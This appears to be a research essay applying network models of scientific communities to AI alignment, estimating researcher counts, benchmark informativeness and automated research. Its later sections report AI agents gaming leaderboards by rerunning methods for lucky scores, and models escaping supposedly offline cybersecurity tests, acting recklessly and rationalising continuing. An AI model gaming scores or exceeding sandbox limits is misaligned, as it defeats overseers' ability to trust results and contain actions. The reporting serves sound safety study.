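Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether researchers were still doing much bacterial research that Palmer could have stopped. They searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, and analysed the text of 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained the letters "acid". Researchers had apparently abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published.

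A wider search of PubMed by Radomski and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They found 10 papers from 1943 to 1953 that mentioned both peptic ulcers and a word beginning with "bacter", and 13 from 1954 to 1964. These made up about 0.4 percent of the ulcer papers in each period, so their share did not visibly drop after Palmer's study. The comparison is rough because most of the 10 earlier papers were not about bacteria as a cause of ulcers.

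Several other developments had already turned researchers away from bacteria. Early bacteriologists suspected the wrong microbes, and their colleagues could not reproduce the findings. Surgeons had success treating ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. During the Second World War, when ulcers became common among soldiers, many doctors blamed stress. Others thought several causes worked together, so the field did not face a simple choice between two options, as agents in the bandit model do.

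We cannot tell from the search when or why the bacterial hypothesis declined, because the search starts in 1943 and covers only English-language papers in one database. The failed replications earlier in the century could have discouraged everyone at once, as bad results do in a complete network, but nobody has shown that they did. The ulcer case therefore no longer supports the Zollman effect, but it doesn't count against the effect either.

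Even the traditional story fits the model badly. Palmer's result was misleading because of how he stained his samples, so examining more patients in the same way would not have corrected it. Other researchers could have spotted the problem, since Freedberg and Barron had warned about this kind of staining in a 1940 paper that Palmer cited. Radomski and colleagues argue that the more people read a flawed study, the more likely one of them is to notice the flaw. The bandit model leaves out this benefit of wide communication because its agents cannot criticise one another's results.

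Radomski and colleagues doubt that philosophers will easily find a replacement case. In a suitable case, a community would have pursued the better theory and then dropped it, mainly because misleading results had spread widely. Continental drift and Mendelian genetics are well-known examples of neglected theories, but dogmatism or other factors might explain the neglect. More often, a community splits over a disputed theory, and some members keep working on it.

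The shortage of examples is only weak evidence against the effect. If a community drops a better theory and never returns to it, nobody finds out that it was better, so historians can identify only the cases in which somebody later revived the theory. For the same reason, supporters of the effect can't assume there are many undiscovered examples.

Laboratory experiments give some support for a related effect in search problems. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers for points while seeing their neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks with local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less. Zollman cites this experiment and several others, including one by Mason and Watts, as evidence that limiting information sometimes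 helps a group. However, *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* reports that Mason and Watts found no significant difference between networks in the chance of success.

### What to estimate for a particular field

Robustness matters less when there is good evidence that the field in question meets the conditions for the effect, because it then doesn't matter that most other fields do not. Rosenstock and colleagues allow for this with their second test, which requires estimates of four things.

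**Effective community size** is the number of people who test the options independently and could keep testing a doubtful one. It can be much smaller than the number of people in the field, because researchers who rely on the same dataset or the same funder may all give up on an option together. Size also protects a community less if everyone starts with similar, moderate beliefs. *Temporal Network Epistemology*, which used data on real contacts, found agreement on the wrong option only in isolated runs of the complete network on harder problems. It attributes the absence of such agreement elsewhere to the size of the networks.

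**Information per researcher-round** can be calculated from the payoff gap and the number of trials, but researchers rarely know either. They could instead ask how far a typical result moves an undecided expert. When results are only weakly informative, the information per researcher-round is about half the square of the typical shift in log-odds. At Zollman's original settings, one batch of trials typically moves an undecided expert from 50 percent to about 53 or 47 percent. At a payoff gap of 0.01, where the cycle's advantage is under 2 points, a batch typically moves her to roughly 80 or 20 percent. Surveying experts before and after new results could give a rough estimate, if they respond to evidence about as strongly as they should.

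**How people choose their work.** We need to estimate how readily researchers leave an option they doubt, and whether anyone keeps testing it afterwards. Sparse communication helps much less if someone keeps testing the option.

Suppose B is better, and sparse links raise the chance of finding this out by Δ but keep the community on the worse option for d extra rounds. The delay is worthwhile only if the community goes on using its final choice for more than d/Δ rounds. If Δ is 8 percentage points, it takes 12.5 rounds of later use to make up for each round of delay. With the 0.88-point advantage found for 100 agents, it takes about 114. This calculation treats early and late successes as equally valuable, so a field that needs an answer by a certain date should give delay more weight.

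## How many independent testers alignment research has

Several people have counted alignment researchers, so community size should be the easiest of the model's conditions to check. But the counts range from a handful to several thousand, depending on who qualifies as an agent. The model predicts almost no benefit from sparse communication at one end of that range and nearly the largest possible benefit at the other.

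### Counting people

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025. This category is broader than alignment research, since it includes testing models for dangerous abilities and securing them against attack. The figure is the sum of rough staff estimates for about 70 organisations, based on their websites, LinkedIn pages and published work. It is probably too low, because it leaves out university researchers and others who study safety at organisations that don't advertise it. The total had been growing by about 21 percent a year, and at that rate it would reach roughly 730 by September 2026.

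Counting authors gives a much larger number. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 9,634 authors who had written only about safety, of whom 1,233 had written at least two papers. Their definition of safety includes topics such as robustness, so many of these people may have no stake in which alignment agenda is best. The count also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears.

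Neither total shows how many people could test a particular agenda. The best source for that is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which estimates the number of full-time staff on many of the agendas it covers. According to the review's *Methodology*, it covers about 70 agendas over the year to 30 November 2025. The estimates include:

- more than 500 people "in some sense" for iterative alignment, the routine work of adjusting models until their output improves
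- 100 to 200 for reverse engineering, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model
- 50 to 100 for sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features
- 10 to 100 for monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer
- 5 to 50 for control, which tries to get useful work safely out of models that may be working against their developers
- 10 to 30 for model diffing, which studies how further training changes a model

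These estimates are guesses, and some of the ranges span a factor of ten. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. In a comment on the LessWrong version, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), a reader whose group's work was listed said the three titles in that entry appeared to be invented, although the links were correct. The estimates can't be added up, because the same person can appear under several agendas.

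Headcounts also don't show how much each person contributes. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, sorted articles from the Alignment Forum and a preprint server into five clusters by the similarity of their text. The five most prolific authors in the cluster on the conceptual foundations of alignment wrote up to 45 percent of its 988 articles, compared with at most 13 percent for the top five in the cluster on systems such as language models. The data are more than four years old, but they show how an agenda with many contributors can depend on a few of them.

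### Individuals or teams

A researcher counts as an agent in the bandit model only if she can choose her own agenda and has the means to keep testing it after others have stopped.

Some researchers at AI companies can apparently choose what they work on. Arb Research warns against treating OpenAI as a single agent and quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." If that is accurate, one company may contain dozens of agents.

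Other decisions are made by teams. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in a progress update that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, after they performed poorly on practical tasks. In the model, this looks more like one agent switching than many people independently reaching the same conclusion. Arb Research still estimates that 50 to 100 people worked on sparse coding that year, so the agenda did not depend on that team.

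Limited access to advanced models further reduces the number of independent testers. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. An agenda that can only be tested on such models may have at most one independent tester per company willing to try it. Arb Research names five organisations for control: Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

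The table shows what each choice of agent would imply. The gaps are new calculations from the benchmark used earlier, with random starting beliefs.

| What counts as an agent | Estimated number | Benchmark gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| An author of two or more conference papers, all on safety | 1,233 | 0.1 |
| A full-time technical safety researcher | about 600 | 0.2 |
| A person working on reverse engineering | 100 to 200 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
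| An organisation doing technical safety research | about 70 | 1.4 |
| A person working on a mid-sized agenda | 10 to 50 | 8.5 to 2.0 |
| An organisation named as working on control | 5 | 7.4 |

The published simulations of ten and a hundred agents roughly match this benchmark, so if each of the 600 researchers counts as an agent, the benefit is probably well below one point. If each agent is instead a team able to test one agenda, the benefit could be close to its peak.

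Whether the community is the whole field or only the people who might work on one agenda matters more than whether the agents are individuals or teams. Even if every researcher counts as an agent, a community of 10 to 50 people around one agenda is small enough for sparse communication to have a noticeable effect.

The counts for single agendas are probably somewhat too low to compare with the model. They cover people now working on an agenda, while the model's community also includes everyone who would take it up if the evidence improved. About half the model's agents start out testing B, so five teams testing control would correspond to a community of about ten. Alignment researchers have dozens of agendas to choose from, so the people who might move to control could outnumber its current staff by much more than two to one. But many of them would need new skills or access to AI models before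 they could move, and until then they can't keep research on control going.

### Whether the testers think alike

In the bandit model, large communities almost always include a confident optimist, so they rarely fail. But a hundred researchers who learned from the same teachers may not provide a hundred independent chances of including one.

Suppose 100 researchers come from ten backgrounds, and everyone from the same background starts with the same credence. The highest starting credence is then the maximum of ten random draws instead of 100. If each round brings only a little evidence, a complete network therefore fails about 11 percent of the time, as often as a community of ten. If all 100 worked alone, the chance that they all ended up with the worse option would be only about 0.2 percent, because researchers with the same starting credence still get independent results. The benchmark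 gap is therefore about 11 points, compared with 1 point for 100 independent starting credences.

Alignment researchers' shared backgrounds are well documented. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that many prominent researchers say they were drawn into the field by the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many early-career researchers train through the same few programmes, such as MATS, which pairs them with mentors. A small circle of donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, pays for much of this training. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder that Transformer discusses, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Arb Research lists the organisation as a funder of at least ten research agendas.

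The researchers also meet often. Most live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and more than 300 attended a two-day meeting in December 2025, according to FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). People who read the same things and hear the same talks could easily form similar opinions about which agendas are promising.

But none of these sources measured researchers' opinions. Transformer argues from interviews, funding ties and published criticism that the field's closeness encourages groupthink and concentrates research in a few clusters. Two of the main sources on the field's concentration also depend on Coefficient Giving, a funder that is part of the concern. It is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, and it paid for Arb Research's review.

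Roytburg and Miller's numbers address a different question, which is who writes papers together. They found that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, who made up only 27 percent of the authors in the network. Part of this difference is automatic, because Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the papers they had written, and co-authors have a paper in common. The figure also measures separation from AI ethics, and two safety specialists who never work with an ethicist can still disagree about control or interpretability.

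There are signs of real disagreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the reverse engineering of models) "misguided", and attributes the surge partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Arb Research lists published critiques of most of the larger agendas. It also reports that leaders at five large AI companies put the chance of an AI catastrophe between about zero and 25 percent. That range makes a single shared outlook less plausible, although the estimates are about risk and not about research agendas.

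Many potential testers have also had little to do with the institutions that Transformer describes. Roytburg and Miller count 9,634 safety authors, far more than the roughly 600 people at known safety organisations, and most of these authors probably entered the subject through ordinary computer science departments. They may bring more varied starting beliefs, but they would protect an agenda only if some of them took it up, and Transformer reports that researchers outside academia often don't publish where academics would see their work.

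Selection can also help, because people usually join an agenda they already believe in, and its founders tend to believe in it most. A dozen researchers committed to an agenda may therefore be more likely to include a confident optimist than a dozen people chosen at random. This protects agendas that already have a founder, but not ideas that everyone was trained to dismiss.

The effective number of starting beliefs could therefore be much smaller than the number of researchers, but nobody has published an estimate of how much smaller. A survey could provide one by asking researchers how likely they think particular agendas are to succeed, then checking whether people who share a mentor, programme or funder give more similar answers than people who share none of these.

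### Copies of an AI model as researchers

AI companies can now add research workers much faster than universities can train them. Suppose a company runs 30,000 copies of one AI model as research agents. If each copy counted as a member of the community, the theoretical model of scientific communities would predict that sparse communication has almost no effect at that size.

However, copies of one model are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ (rho). The average of m equally reliable results is then only as precise as the average of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, a standard result in statistics. For 30,000 copies, a correlation of 0.01 leaves the equivalent of about 100 independent testers, 0.1 leaves about 10, and 0.5 leaves about 2. Adding more copies would hardly change these numbers. The correlations are only illustrations,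 since the true value for alignment experiments is unknown and presumably differs from task to task.

Even if AI copies made independent errors, they would not necessarily be new members of the community. If a human team decides what its copies work on, they will all leave an agenda when the team does. In the model, their work would therefore count as more trials by one agent, the team.

More trials would still reduce the value of sparse links. If ten teams at Zollman's original settings each ran 100 times as many trials with independent errors, the information per researcher-round would rise from 0.008 to 0.8, which would remove most of the cycle network's advantage. If the extra trials came from copies whose errors correlate at 0.1, they would provide only as much information as a ninefold increase in independent trials, and the figure would rise to about 0.07.

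The danger is greater if the teams don't allow for the correlation. Suppose each batch of results comes from ten copies whose errors correlate at 0.11, and the researchers treat the copies as independent. The correlation doubles the variance of the pooled evidence. A researcher who starts with a credence of 0.9 in the better option would normally have about an 11 percent chance of ever giving up on it. Here the chance rises to about 33 percent, the square root of the earlier probability. This assumes that each round changes her credence only slightly and that the errors are new each time. If the copies make the same error in every round, further trials will not correct it, however the researchers communicate.

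### When every scientist asks the same tool

AI may also make human researchers more alike by giving them all the same advice. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates this on an NK landscape, the kind of search problem with many local peaks described earlier. Each of the 100 agents holds a solution of 20 binary digits, which represents her beliefs, tools and methods. Each digit's payoff depends on five of the others. A few agents have far more network links than the rest.

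In each round, an agent has a 25 percent chance of learning from her neighbours, in which case she copies the best solution among them if it beats her own. Otherwise she explores by changing one digit at random. O'Brien and colleagues then added an AI tool that suggests values for the last four digits of a solution. They tried two versions:

- The shared tool takes the four digits from one of the most successful agents in the community, regardless of who is asking.
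- The personalised tool tries all 16 combinations of the four digits on the agent's own solution and gives her the best.

Agents accept a suggestion only if it improves their payoff. In the first study, agents sometimes ask the tool instead of learning from neighbours, as when a scientist asks for a summary of the literature. In the second, they sometimes ask it instead of exploring, as when a scientist asks for an analysis of complex data. O'Brien and colleagues compared communities with the shared tool, the personalised tool and no tool, along with a mixed community in which half the agents had the personalised tool. They ran 1,000 simulations at each setting.

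When the tool replaced learning from neighbours, the community with the shared tool improved quickly at first but then got stuck on a poorer solution. Its members' solutions also became similar faster than those in the community without AI. When agents used the tool in a quarter of the rounds they would otherwise have spent learning from neighbours, the community with the personalised tool did best. When they used it in three quarters, that community also got stuck, and the mixed community did best.

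When the tool replaced exploration, the shared version always gave the worst results. At the lower rate, the personalised version again did best, with the mixed community just behind. At the higher rate, the personalised version did worse than having no AI, while the mixed community still did better.

The two studies seem to show different kinds of harm. In the second, frequent use of the tool cuts exploration from 75 percent of rounds to about 19 percent, and late in the simulation the tool rarely finds an improvement, so agents lose rounds in which they might have discovered something. In the first study, agents explore just as often as before, so lost exploration can't explain why the community with the shared tool falls behind. A more likely cause is that its members get similar advice.

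On a much more rugged landscape, where each digit's payoff depended on ten others, agents with the personalised tool gained from asking it more often, so heavy use was not always harmful.

These results apply more directly to finding new ideas than to testing known ones. Payoffs on the landscape are exact, and the personalised tool always finds the best combination of its four digits, so the simulations contain no misleading results and no shared errors of judgement. If a real model wrongly rated an agenda as hopeless, it could discourage everyone who consulted it, a risk that O'Brien and colleagues did not simulate. The success of the mixed community suggests keeping some researchers working without the tool that everyone else uses, as a precaution.

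### The range of effective sizes

The evidence allows the field as a whole an effective size of anywhere from about five to several hundred independent testers. It could be several hundred only if individual researchers choose their own work and hold largely independent beliefs. It is about five if only a few organisations can test an agenda and each acts as a unit.

For a single agenda, 5 to 50 independent testers is a more reasonable estimate. That range includes the five organisations named for control and most of Arb Research's headcounts for mid-sized agendas. The largest agendas, such as reverse engineering, may exceed it if their members decide independently. The smallest may have only one team, in which case there is no network to design. AI agents directed by existing teams do not raise the estimate, but agents that have their own budgets and run on differently trained models might.

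Across most of that range, the model predicts a benefit of 2 to 9 percentage points if the other conditions hold. The community working on an agenda is therefore small enough for sparse communication to matter, provided its results are about as uninformative as those in Zollman's simulations.

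## How hard it is to tell good alignment agendas from bad ones

Alignment researchers can often tell which of two methods does better on a particular test. A single experiment may be enough, in which case sparse communication would not help. Judging which agenda deserves more people and money is much harder, because researchers have to generalise from a few tests to many uses, including uses in AI systems that do not exist yet.

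### Putting real comparisons on the model's scale

The formula for information per researcher-round, 8ε²n, also applies to tests of alignment methods. Suppose a trial is one test question, a safe answer is a success, and methods succeed about half the time. If the better method leads by 5 percentage points and a researcher asks 200 questions, she gets 8 × 0.05² × 200 = 4 units of information, where one unit is a shift of 1 in log-odds. Among ten agents, the cycle's advantage is already below 2 points at 0.8 units, so this comparison is too easy for the Zollman effect.

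If the better method leads by 1 point and she asks 100 questions, she gets 0.08 units, and chance makes the better method look worse about 42 percent of the time. That makes the problem hard enough for the cycle to help, and its advantage should be between 2 and 8 points.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The formula assumes the researcher already knows the older method's success rate. If she has to measure both methods on separate questions, she gets half as much information. If success rates are near 90 percent instead of 50, the same gap between the methods gives her almost three times as much information, because the results vary less.

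Many studies report scores instead of success rates. The information from such a study is about 2z², where z is the true gap divided by the standard error of the measured gap. For success rates near one half, z is 2ε√n, so this matches 8ε²n.

Published gaps between methods tend to overstate the information, because chance widens some of them. Two identical methods rarely get identical scores, so putting their measured gap into the formula gives 2 units on average instead of zero. Only values well above 2 show that a comparison was easy.

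### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and each number usually responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as baseball or deception. They could then detect a concept by checking its feature, or steer the model by turning the feature up. In early 2025, three studies compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on these tasks.

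Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their negative results in March 2025. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect prompts that ask for something harmful. They used 4,046 examples for training and another 3,850 to test the probes on unfamiliar data, including unseen jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training).

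Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A linear probe, which uses all the activations directly, scored 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe that used one autoencoder feature could not fit even its training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder loses information. A linear probe on its reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar data than a probe on the original activations. If half of the 3,850 examples were harmful, the standard error is about 0.004, so this gap is about 12 standard errors. But the unfamiliar data contained only two new jailbreaks, so the effective sample size for judging how well autoencoder probes handle new jailbreaks in general is closer to 2 than to 3,850. Smith and colleagues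 also point out that they used autoencoder features to find and remove misleading patterns in their training data, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make a language model include a given concept in its text. It tested 500 concepts at two layers of each of two Gemma 2 models, and a separate language model rated the text from 0 to 2. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.89 on average, sparse autoencoders scored 0.17, and difference in means, another simple method, scored 0.24. Difference in means subtracts the average activations for text without the concept from the average for text with it, then adds the result to the model's activations.

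The difficulty of the comparison depended on the rival method. Prompting beat sparse autoencoders on 94.5 percent of concepts, so one concept gives about 2.5 units. Difference in means won by much less, and its lead varied by layer. The table applies 8ε²n to its win rates.

| Model and layer | Win rate of difference in means | Units from 500 concepts | Units from 20 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 63.2% | 70 | 2.8 |
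| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 55.2% | 11 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 64.3% | 82 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 52.2% | 2 | 0.08 |

At layer 31, two identical methods would on average produce a figure this high, so 500 concepts were not enough to show which method was better there. A team that could test only 20 concepts would struggle to tell which method was better at two of the four layers.

In the third study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders would help someone who already had other tools. They collected 113 datasets, with an average of 1,945 test examples each. For each dataset, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and measured it on the test examples. When they added autoencoder probes to the candidates, they picked one for 14 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding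 autoencoder probes also did not help on average when training data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

With 1,945 test examples and success rates near one half, a lead of 1 point in accuracy corresponds to about 1.6 units, and a lead of 0.1 points to 0.016. Differences that barely change the average are therefore very hard to detect on a single dataset.

However, weak baselines, not small samples, had misled the team earlier. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, calls the new results "substantially more negative" than those in a previous post. The researchers had repeatedly found an advantage for sparse autoencoders that disappeared once they built a stronger baseline. More test examples would only have made them more confident in the false advantage.

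The three studies also overlap. All of them relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, and Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on two of the three. If Gemma Scope is a poor example of what sparse autoencoders can do, all three results are too pessimistic.

### What the 2026 studies added

A sparse autoencoder's features come without names, so Wu and colleagues used automatically generated descriptions, and warned that poor descriptions could partly explain the low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs?* by matching features to the tags on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. Prompting still did better than steering, but with tags from several forums, steering scores came close to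 those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute and scored about 0.6 in *AxBench* on the same model.

The two studies steered towards different concepts. Stack Exchange tags are simpler than many of the automated descriptions, and prompting also scored higher with them. Some of the gain came from choosing better features, since the features Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even under their old descriptions. Still, their result suggests that *AxBench* underestimated what sparse autoencoders can do, and running it on thousands more concepts with the same descriptions would not have revealed this.

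Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders with one component fixed at random values, or kept close to them, scored nearly as well as fully trained ones or slightly better. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. In artificial data where the true features were known, three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features but accounted for about 71 percent of the variation.

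A researcher could therefore get good scores on all the usual measures without finding the features the model uses. In a smaller example, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) tested 13 autoencoders and found that neither sparsity nor accurate reconstruction reliably predicted how well steering against jailbreaks balanced safety and usefulness.

### From one task to a whole agenda

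Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening but said these alone were not enough to make them change direction. They gave sparse autoencoders lower priority partly because other teams had also reported negative findings, and they wrote that "no individual negative result is a strong update". A simple calculation shows how this can be true even when each experiment is precise.

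Suppose that methods from a promising agenda beat the best simple baseline on 60 percent of important tasks, and methods from an unpromising one do so on 40 percent. A researcher who knows for certain whether a method beat the baseline on one task learns 8 × 0.1² × 1 = 0.08 units about the agenda. Thousands of test examples can make her more certain of the result on that task, but they cannot raise this figure. She learns as much about the agenda as she would learn about a 1-point gap from 100 test questions.

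Under the same assumption, 113 tasks with independent outcomes would give about 9 units. But the 113 datasets in the probing study all test the same skill, mostly with the same autoencoders. If the correlation between outcomes on any two datasets is 0.1, the 113 datasets count as about nine independent tasks and give 0.7 units. At a correlation of 0.5, they count as two and give 0.16 units.

The 60 and 40 percent are assumptions, and nobody appears to have measured the correlations. The calculation also ignores the size of each win, though a large defeat on a suitable task should count for more than a narrow one. Even so, it implies that a typical study of sparse autoencoders provides roughly 0.1 to 1 unit of evidence about the agenda. In the lower part of that range, the agenda is hard enough to judge that sparse communication would make a noticeable difference, provided that each team's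 bad luck is independent of the others'.

### What cheap automated trials change

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to correct ten alignment failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, thought of training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received a score for it. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Across all the runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods.

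For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each researcher could spend up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues turned the ideas into code and trained models with them. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20 percent.

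Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not see their scores and revise. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, averaging about 200 questions each. If 150 equally good methods each answered 800 independent questions, the luckiest would score about 5 percentage points above its true success rate. Luck of that size cannot explain the result for deception, but it could easily change the order of the leading methods.

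With 800 questions near a success rate of one half, a 5-point gap gives 16 units and a 1-point gap gives 0.64, so one half-hour run can be enough to detect a large gap. Because runs are short, agents can also repeat them, and ten runs on fresh questions would raise the information about a 1-point gap to 6.4 units. Repeating a run on the same questions would help less, because it averages out luck in training but not in which questions the benchmark contains. After enough repeats, the number of questions limits n more than computing power does.

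Some agents learned to exploit this luck by rerunning an existing method in the hope of a better score. Such reruns made up 26 of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues confirmed as cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun.

Sparse communication should be less useful for failures that have good benchmarks, because testing an idea on them takes little effort. One experiment in the study fits this. Agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3 percent of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1 percent when they couldn't. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance. Agents also tended to settle on one approach per failure, and 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy were of the same basic type. Yet scores kept rising while the variety of ideas declined slightly, as one might expect on problems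 that are easy in the model's sense.

Side effects were harder to detect than improvements. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. One check measured how well the model followed instructions on 200 prompts, and could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on this check fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but each drop was small enough to pass. If the methods had no real effect, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. A team with only its own result could have dismissed the drop as noise, so in this case sharing results exposes a problem.

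Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) automate the same kind of work as Chen and colleagues. Their paper, *A3*, describes an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. If such systems spread, n could grow a hundredfold for agendas that can be scored automatically but stay the same for the rest.

### A theoretical problem with no agreed test

Chen and colleagues name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of alignment research that is hard to supervise. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in 2021 using the example of an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might know the diamond is gone, while a person watching the video would think it was safe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a way to train the AI to report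 what it knows instead of what the person would believe.

Some alignment researchers state what would count as success. One researcher proposes a training method, and another tries to describe a plausible way it could produce an AI that gives the answers a person would expect. The proposal succeeds only if nobody can find such a counterexample. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't give a success rate or a number of trials. A counterexample rules out one proposal but is little evidence about whether a better one exists.

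In alignment research, the nearest thing to a trial is a period of work. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of work has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem if it has a solution. A year without success then multiplies a researcher's odds that a solution exists by 0.9, which lowers her credence from 50 percent to 47 percent. After ten such years, her credence is 26 percent, yet a solvable problem would still be unsolved after ten years 35 percent of the time. Under this assumption, a year of failure changes her credence about as little as one batch of trials does at Zollman's original settings.

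By this measure, the choice between pursuing the problem and leaving it is very hard, but it is not clear that fewer links between researchers would help. Researchers would still know that nobody has announced a solution, however little they talked to each other. And a researcher who misses a counterexample may spend months on a proposal that colleagues have already ruled out, much as groups in Borg and colleagues' model did worse when they missed an objection.

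### Random error and shared error

In the bandit model, sparse communication guards against random error but not against errors that everyone shares. In alignment research, random error comes from which questions a benchmark contains, how a training run turns out or which task a team happens to pick.

Everyone who relies on a flawed benchmark shares its error. For example, a benchmark might reward models for recognising test questions and behaving well on them, even though this has little to do with how more capable systems will act.

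More questions reduce only the random error. Suppose that one method will make future systems safer than another by 5 points, and that a benchmark's estimate of this gap contains a shared error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The information is then 2 × 0.05²/(0.25/n + 0.1²):

- 200 questions give 0.44 units.
- 2 million questions give 0.50 units.

With this much shared error, the benchmark ranks the worse method higher about 31 percent of the time, no matter how many questions researchers add or how they communicate.

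Researchers may also be very sure of the wrong answer. Suppose the benchmark puts the worse method 5 points ahead. A researcher who ignores shared error will treat 200 questions as 4 units of evidence, and ten who pool their results will count 40. They will think the problem is easy even though their test cannot solve it.

More varied tests help. If somebody combined the results of ten benchmarks with independent errors of the same size, they would favour the worse method only about 6 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues found something similar in training, where methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. Fewer links between groups would reduce shared error only if they led the groups to build different tests.

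Both kinds of error affected the work on sparse autoencoders. One team may have the bad luck to pick an unsuitable task, and another may choose better. But poor feature descriptions and measures that restricted autoencoders can pass mislead every team that uses them. In eliciting latent knowledge, the judges could all overlook the same counterexample.

### Whether today's tests predict later behaviour

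The best evidence that benchmark gains reflect real improvement comes from tests that nobody used to develop the methods. For all ten failures in Chen and colleagues' study, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Almost every failure also improved on Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another. Petri scores improved as benchmark scores rose, which would be surprising if the benchmarks measured only how well a model handles their particular questions.

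A second argument, based on accidents, is that tests might rank models correctly even when they underestimate how badly a model can behave. A correct ranking is often enough for choosing between methods. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both behaviours before the incidents. The model in the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5, also did worst on later tests of the same tendencies.

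The same incidents provide the best argument on the other side. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no legitimate solution. The tests that single out Mythos 5 came after the incidents, so they show that researchers can measure a problem once they know about it, but not that anyone could have predicted it. Anthropic is also cautious about its reconstructions of the incident, because newer models took harmful actions in them only after stating that the situation was simulated, which it was.

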